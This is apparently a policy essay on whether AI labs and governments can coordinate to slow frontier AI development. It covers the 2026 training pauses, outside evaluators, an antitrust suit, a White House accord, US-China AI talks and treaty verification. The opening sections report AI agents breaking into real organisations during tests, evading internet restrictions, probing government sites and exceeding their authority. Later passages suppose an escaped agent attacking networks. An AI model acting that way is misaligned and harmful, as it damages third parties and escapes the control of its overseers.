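By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) and slowed other development after the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says the pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks, and that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

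OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had evaded restrictions on its internet access on September 20, and that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models and any evaluation or use that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government sites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in tests.

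These pauses look much more like each firm's response to its own failures than like cooperation. Under a tacit agreement, a company would slow down because it expected others to, and speed up again if they didn't. Each of these pauses followed incidents involving the firm's own agents, and the August pauses came before Amodei's essay. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident of its additional safeguards, a condition that doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

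A developer whose agents attack strangers also has selfish reasons to stop. It faces lawsuits, angry customers and the threat of regulation, so a short pause may benefit it whatever the other companies do. As with the truces on the Western Front, restraint that may have been in each side's interest anyway is poor evidence of cooperation.

The best evidence of reciprocity concerns outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to using them unilaterally, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) offers an explanation that requires no threat of retaliation. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. In the race model, some kinds of caution may raise a company's score by attracting better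 staff. This incentive could well work for evaluators, who slow a company only slightly, but it is less likely to work for a long delay that gives rivals time to overtake.

The promise has also shrunk in practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the companies for letting evaluators in but finds that they haven't granted the full access that an employee has, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Payment is another problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Unlike the judge in the law merchant model, who collects small fees from many traders, an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one company has a strong reason to keep that company happy.

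### Courts and the White House

The law can make cooperation harder as well as easier. If a court fined each player in the usual prisoner's dilemma 2.5 for agreeing to cooperate, each player's payoff for mutual cooperation would fall from 3 to 0.5, less than the 1 each gets for mutual defection.

American antitrust law might have that effect on pacing. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The case was still at an early stage in late October, when the plaintiffs were opposing SpaceXAI's attempt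 to move its part of the dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026).

Holland & Knight thinks a joint slowdown carries a real antitrust risk. An agreement among competitors to limit output is illegal, whatever its motive, if its only purpose is to restrict competition, and a court might see a joint slowdown that way. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The firm suggests that companies would face much less legal risk if they researched safety together but each set its own timetable. But separate timetables are the danger described in the race model. Companies remain free to cooperate tacitly, but that is hard when the prize is large.

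Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman said that companies could begin without one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers to competitors.

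The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption in November, and almost none wanted Congress to write one either. The most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety work from a cartel, but that the agencies should give guidance, for example by telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One respondent noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, so the government should regulate them directly. Under that approach, the law would set the pace for all the companies, so they wouldn't need to agree on one themselves.

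The White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Meta signed it, which is an advantage over Amodei's proposal. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and its reported terms don't limit the speed of development.

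In his November essay, Amodei instead calls for a law requiring companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent unrestrained AI self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the reports and audits would effectively constrain companies. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and keeps another for its own use.

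### Washington and Beijing

If Chinese companies don't slow down, American companies' lead limits how much time they can gain by slowing down themselves, as Amodei accepts. He hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump puts the lead at a year or more, perhaps a year and a half. If it is twelve months and Chinese developers keep their present pace, American companies could work at two-thirds of their current speed for three years before China caught up. That would gain them one year and use up the whole lead. They could gain more if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, because the Chinese developers would then slow down too.

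Amodei therefore wants to slow American development and tighten controls on chip exports to China at the same time. The New Indian Express identifies this as the Subversion case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. In the Leuven model, a laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

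The United States and China agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and promised a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other. Trump said afterwards that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

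War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence policy, points out that the agreement includes no enforcement or verification and does nothing to restrain development. It compares the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helped them avoid misunderstandings during two wars in the Middle East. In repeated-game terms, a hotline deals with false alarms. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese network, a quick call might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. A hotline is valuable for this, but it doesn't reduce what either side would gain by racing, and a state that had attacked deliberately could also claim it was an accident.

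Progress since then has been slow. Before a further summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should help the two sides prevent misunderstandings and share ways of testing advanced models, Mint reported. In mid-November the incident channel still wasn't working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

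The meeting produced warm words and a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that when reporters asked what those would be, Trump replied that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions.

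The most specific result was an understanding about weapons. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Compliance with even a written version would have been hard to check, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or just approved it. The leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

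### What inspectors could count

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows what verification involves. It took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number, and the two sides exchanged lists of their forces twice a year. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and its inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it.

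No court or police could enforce the treaty, so it relied on retaliation, as cooperation in a repeated game does. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States withheld its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. This was close to tit for tat, but it didn't bring Russia back, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A state can learn through verification that the other side has defected and still have no good way to respond.

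AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can measure how fast an AI is improving itself. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. A similar problem limited the 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions because the parties couldn't detect them from a distance.

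By the same logic, an AI treaty might limit something inspectors could see, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre. But if better methods doubled what developers could get from each chip, a country could stay within the limit and still move twice as fast. Amodei concedes that companies may be able to game limits on inputs. Evaluators inside the laboratories could learn far more, but they would also learn who was ahead, and in the race model that knowledge increases the danger. Trump has ruled out much openness for a similar reason, saying that a country doesn't open up when it is leading.

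### Measured against the four requirements

An effective institution has to identify the actor, observe the act, impose a loss larger than the gain, and do so in time. Identifying the actor is the easiest of these in AI development. Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that only a few companies can do it, and governments know which ones. A secret military programme would be harder to find.

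Observation is much weaker, partly because evaluators lack full access and partly because nobody has defined what the companies are supposed to do. Altman says that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but an evaluator can't measure how fast a company would otherwise have gone. The petrol chains in Perth could tell that a rival had defected because everyone knew that prices went up on Thursday. Companies that want to pace each other need an equally clear rule, such as a fixed period of testing before each larger training run. An honest evaluator could then report a breach without revealing anything about a model's abilities.

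No existing arrangement penalizes a company or state that refuses to slow down. The accord is voluntary, and the antitrust suit threatens only companies that slow down together. The United States can put strong pressure on China through its control over advanced chips, but chip restrictions give China no reason to slow down if Washington would impose them either way to preserve its lead.

Time may be the hardest requirement to meet. New START took effect about 22 months after the American and Russian presidents agreed to negotiate it, and their governments had decades of practice and a previous treaty to work from. An AI treaty on the same schedule, starting in December 2026, would take effect in October 2028. In September, Amodei warned of swarms that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Even if the danger came a year later than he warned, it would arrive before the treaty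 took effect. Congress could bind the American companies sooner, and they make up most of the frontier, but Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.
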